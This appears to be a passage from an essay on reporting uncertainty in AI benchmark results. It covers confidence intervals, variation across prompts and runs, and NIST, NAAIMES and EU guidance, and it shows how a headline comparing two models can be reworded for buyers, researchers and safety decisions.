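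Researchers also disagree about whether language models have a single underlying ranking. Zhang and colleagues think that giving every model the same preparation reveals one. Others regard contradictory rankings as useful information about models' different strengths, and advise choosing a model by the benchmark closest to one's needs. Zhang and colleagues reply that even benchmarks for the same skill rank models differently, and that no benchmark exactly matches a real application.

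The image experiments give reason to doubt that training every model on a task before testing it is enough to make rankings agree across tasks. Fang and colleagues did this for each practical task, with careful tuning, and ImageNet rank still did little to predict which of the better models would do best. Zhang and colleagues used only established benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. The missing experiment is to train language models on several companies' own tasks and check whether they rank in the same order as on public benchmarks, particularly among models of similar size.

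A regularity can be both approximate and conditional, so a useful claim usually needs both a margin and a scope. Hardt's rankings, for example, hold well for image-recognition designs with large gaps between them, trained from scratch on web pictures. They hold less well for good models on practical images, and for language models with different amounts of practice. Applying a ranking outside the conditions where it was established requires new evidence, even if the ranking was perfect within them.

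## How uncertainty should be reported

Suppose the 200 questions in the earlier comparison of two models were about science. Model A got 140 right and model B got 150, in one run each, and B's developer announces that model B is better at science than model A. Readers of that announcement can't tell how big the gap was, how many questions there were or what kind of science they covered. Bean and colleagues found that research articles often leave out the uncertainty too.

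### What each addition lets a reader check

Researchers and standards bodies have proposed several things that evaluators could publish with a score.

| Published with the score | What a reader can check | What the reader still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| An interval | Whether chance could explain the result | Bias and the effect of the set-up |
| Separate figures for items, runs and set-ups | Where the variation comes from | Variation from anything the evaluator kept fixed |
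| Results under several prompts or scaffolds | Whether the conclusion survives a change of set-up | Set-ups nobody tried |
| The result on every item | The arithmetic and, if the text is included, the quality of the questions | Whether the model saw the questions in training |
| A written limit on the claim | Whether a headline goes further than the test | Whether the claim is true within its limits |

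Adding an interval takes almost no work. For comparisons, Anthropic recommends also publishing the gap between the two models' scores, the standard error of that gap and the correlation between the models' results. With the correlation, a reader who has only the two scores can work out the paired interval. For B's lead, the paired interval is −1 to +11 points, while the unpaired interval is −4 to +14.

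Reporting run-to-run and question-to-question variation separately can reveal differences that an average hides. In an example NIST gives from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of hard tasks, a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. The table results varied less from run to run than the logic results, but more from question to question. A majority vote over several runs would therefore probably help more with the logic task, while a user of the table task would do better to find out which questions the model fails.

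Most published intervals cover variation from items and runs but not from set-ups. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that evaluators should measure the effect of set-ups by rewording prompts, changing data formats and simulating technical faults. When the Princeton researchers tested 14 models, agents often coped with faults such as timeouts but failed on reworded versions of the same request.

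Testing several prompts also takes several runs of each. Suppose B leads by 5 points with one prompt and trails by 2 with another. If four-fifths of the variance in the comparison is prediction noise, which is close to what Wang found on one maths test, this 7-point swing is less than two standard errors, so the change of prompt may have had no effect. Two or three prompts can show that a lead depends on the prompt, but they are too few to show how much results vary across all the prompts people might use, or that a lead would hold across them.

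A written limit is the only addition in the table that directly addresses what people claim. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes one for trials that give some people access to AI and compare them with others. Each study should name the people, tasks, organisations and AI system to which its findings apply, and the further evidence that a wider claim would need. The same rule would suit benchmarks if they named types of question instead of types of people.

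### What official guidance asks for

NIST's AI 800-2 is voluntary guidance on running benchmarks and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it as an initial public draft in January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. According to Princeton University's comment on the draft, NIST asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty, qualify their claims and consider publishing item-level results alongside averages. NIST describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. It also warns that prompt format and test conditions may add variation that the statistical analysis leaves out, and treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

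NIST's AI 800-3, a finished report from February 2026, covers the statistics. It asks evaluators to state which accuracy they are estimating and what assumptions they are making. It also demonstrates a statistical model that estimates an ability for each AI system and a difficulty for each question, much as Nguyen and Fithian did with METR's tasks. The model gives narrower intervals from the same data if its assumptions are right, but the intervals may be too narrow if they are wrong. The method provides some ways to check the assumptions. NIST leaves the choice of method to the evaluator.

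The July 2026 guide from NAAIMES, the international network of AI measurement bodies, is more practical. It asks for:

- a standard error or interval with each result
- several runs per item
- a record of the model version, provider and settings
- full logs of the tested model and of any model that graded it
- a comparison of automatic grades with human ones on a representative sample

NAAIMES also recommends that evaluators adjust prompts and settings on different questions from those they use for the final result. Otherwise they may pick a prompt that happens to suit the test. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustments and the rest for the result, though it says the absolute number of questions usually matters more. On a 200-question test, this split would leave 40 to 60 questions for the result, and the margin on B's lead would grow from 6 points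 either way to between 11 and 14. A team with only 200 questions would do better to adjust its prompts on a few dozen of them, or on another test.

NAAIMES is advisory, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results or how to test how likely models are to misbehave. It also excludes agents, though it says many of its practices apply to them and refers readers to AI 800-2 and other documents for the rest. It therefore gives evaluators little help with staged scenarios or the choice of scaffold, where a standard interval leaves out the most uncertainty. NAAIMES also says it is an open question what evaluators should prioritize if they can't do everything.

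The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is worded more firmly. NAAIMES notes that the code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, internal validity (roughly, that flaws in the test don't explain the result) and external validity.

Guidance on other kinds of evaluation is still at an early stage. In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* announced a draft on measuring uplift, or how much AI improves what people can do, which was open for comment until 22 February.

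### Whether to include bias in the interval

If B kept its 5-point lead on a test of 10,000 questions, the interval would run from about 4 to 6 points. Like any interval for sampling error, it would not account for contamination. Many readers would still consider the matter settled, perhaps assuming that the interval covers everything that could have gone wrong.

The evaluator could add a range for bias. Laboratories that calibrate instruments routinely combine the variation they have measured with their judgement about errors they haven't measured. Suppose the evaluator of A and B thinks that contamination could have moved the gap by up to 3 points either way. Widening the interval by that much at each end gives a lead of 1 to 9 points. But nobody can check the 3-point estimate, so an evaluator who wanted a clearer win could have chosen 1 point and published an interval of 3 to 7.

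Cotra has a similar objection to how companies report risk. She argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on "opaque judgment", and that companies don't make structured claims about safety that others could cleanly verify or refute. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but a range for bias has the same fault if it is reported without reasons.

Evaluators can make such a range easier to audit by basing it on a measurement, such as the drop in scores on newly written questions, and by setting it before they see the results. NAAIMES considers it best practice to agree on the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before testing begins. Publishing the range separately from the sampling interval would let readers who disagree with the range substitute their own.

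If nobody has measured the bias, it may be better to report how large it would have to be to overturn the conclusion than to guess its size. On the 10,000-question test, B's lead would no longer be statistically significant if contamination had added about 4 points to it. Readers can then judge whether an effect that large is plausible.

### Publishing the answers without leaking the test

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that every evaluation already produces a record of each question, response and score, but evaluators routinely discard this record after calculating the average. To show that sharing these records is feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each entry stores the original question separately from the prompt the model received, so readers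 can check whether two scores came from the same set-up.

Outsiders can use such records to find faulty questions. The Princeton University researchers used the customer-service test tau-bench to measure whether agents could tell which tasks they would get right. Some answer keys were wrong, so agents that were rightly confident looked overconfident. When the researchers removed tasks with known errors, almost every agent's result improved. Transcripts also showed that the most common rule violations were wrong charges and refunds, which nobody could have learned from the overall scores.

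The objection is that the next models will learn from published questions and answers. The OpenEval paper describes this problem as tractable. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, sees a lasting trade-off. An auditor may have to keep a test secret so that developers can't cheat, but the public and policymakers then know less about how it works. In summer 2026, NIST launched a testing programme that scores models on data their developers haven't seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the agency cautioned against reading too much into early results because the programme starts with few datasets.

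However, many of the checks don't require the questions. For A and B, a 200-row file could list each question's number, its source passage or topic, and whether each model answered it correctly. This would be enough to recalculate the paired interval and account for questions that share a passage or topic, without giving a future model anything to memorise. The file wouldn't reveal errors in the answer key, so an independent reviewer would still need to read the questions in confidence.

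Outsiders can also analyse results they never see. In Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which ran from September to November 2026, teams wrote programs to predict whether an AI system would answer a given question correctly. They could train the programs on public item-level results, but the organisers scored the programs on unreleased responses.

### Paying for more runs

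Asking two models 200 questions once produces 400 answers, while using three prompts per question and running each prompt four times produces 4,800. The Princeton University researchers, who used five runs per task, want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because a single success may be luck. NAAIMES also recommends several runs but tells evaluators to balance the number against their budget.

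How many times to run each question depends on the claim. For a claim about average accuracy on similar questions, it is better to spend the budget on new questions than on reruns, as the earlier comparison showed. A claim that a model can do a task reliably requires repeating the task. An evaluator who can afford only one run per question can still publish a score with an interval, but should make no claim about reliability.

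### Imperfect evaluation or none

Manheim argues that ignoring evaluations is as much of a mistake as trusting them, although he accepts most of the criticisms, including contamination, unclear set-ups and scores that have no obvious meaning on their own. Some people who said AI would never match humans at particular tasks have kept finding reasons to dismiss its progress, and some who expected superhuman general AI now insist that it has arrived. He thinks both groups disregard useful evidence. He also thinks that for policymakers, the usual alternative to using imperfect evaluations is deciding without evidence.

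A simple example illustrates his point that the first piece of data is the most valuable. Suppose someone knows nothing about a model's accuracy and thinks every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Their best guess is 50%, with a typical error of 29 points. A test with only 20 questions would reduce that error to about 10 points. If bias adds a separate error of typically 10 points, the total is about 14, which is still only half the original error.

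The same small test is nearly useless for choosing between models whose scores are a few points apart, and treating its result as exact could do harm. Manheim's case is therefore strongest when readers know what the evaluators measured and how. He asks for an exact account of what evaluators did, context that shows what the result implies, and a plan for acting on it, because information that changes nobody's decision has no practical value.

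### Rewriting the headline

The headline about A and B can be brought into line with the evidence in a few steps.

| Headline | What the change does |
|---|---|
| Model B is better at science than Model A | |
| Model B is better at answering science questions than Model A | Replaces a broad ability with the task |
| Model B beat Model A on a science test, 75% to 70% | Replaces a general claim with a past result |
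| Model B beat Model A by 150 to 140 on 200 multiple-choice science questions | Adds the size and format of the test |
| Model B got 150 of 200 multiple-choice science questions right and Model A got 140, too close to show which is better | Adds the uncertainty |

The text below the headline can state that each model answered each question once, with the same prompt and no tools, and that the 95% interval for B's lead on similar questions is −1 to +11 points. If the questions were already public, the text should also state that the interval doesn't account for contamination.

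B's true lead could be as large as 11 points, so "too close to show which is better" doesn't mean that the models are equally good. A headline that called them tied would also be an overstatement.

### The same result for three decisions

A buyer needs a prediction of how a model will perform on their own work. According to Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, a prospective user needs the conditions of the test, the uncertainty in its results and how far they apply in the user's own setting, as well as the score. A note to the buyer could read: "There is about a 94% probability that B is better than A on questions like these, but its lead may be very small. We haven't tried either model on our own documents." If B costs much more, the buyer should first test both on a sample of real work.

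A researcher who claims a difference has to show that chance is unlikely to explain it. The result would read: "We found no significant difference between the models (gap 5 points, 95% interval −1 to +11, *p* = 0.15)." *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the number of questions needed to detect a true 5-point gap from about 620 to about 1,050.

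The same wording could be dangerous in a safety decision. Suppose the questions test knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, and B is the successor to A. "We found no significant increase in dangerous knowledge" would be accurate, even though the data are compatible with an increase of 11 points. The developer has to show that the risk is low, so the upper end of the interval matters most, as it does when a thousand test runs produce no misconduct.

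If the developer's policy requires extra safeguards for any model with a true accuracy above 80%, B's score of 75% isn't enough to exempt it from them. The score's 95% Wilson interval runs from 68.6% to 80.5%, and a better prompt or scaffold might raise the score. The developer should write: "B scored 75% in this set-up. We can't rule out that its true accuracy is above 80%, so we will apply the extra safeguards."
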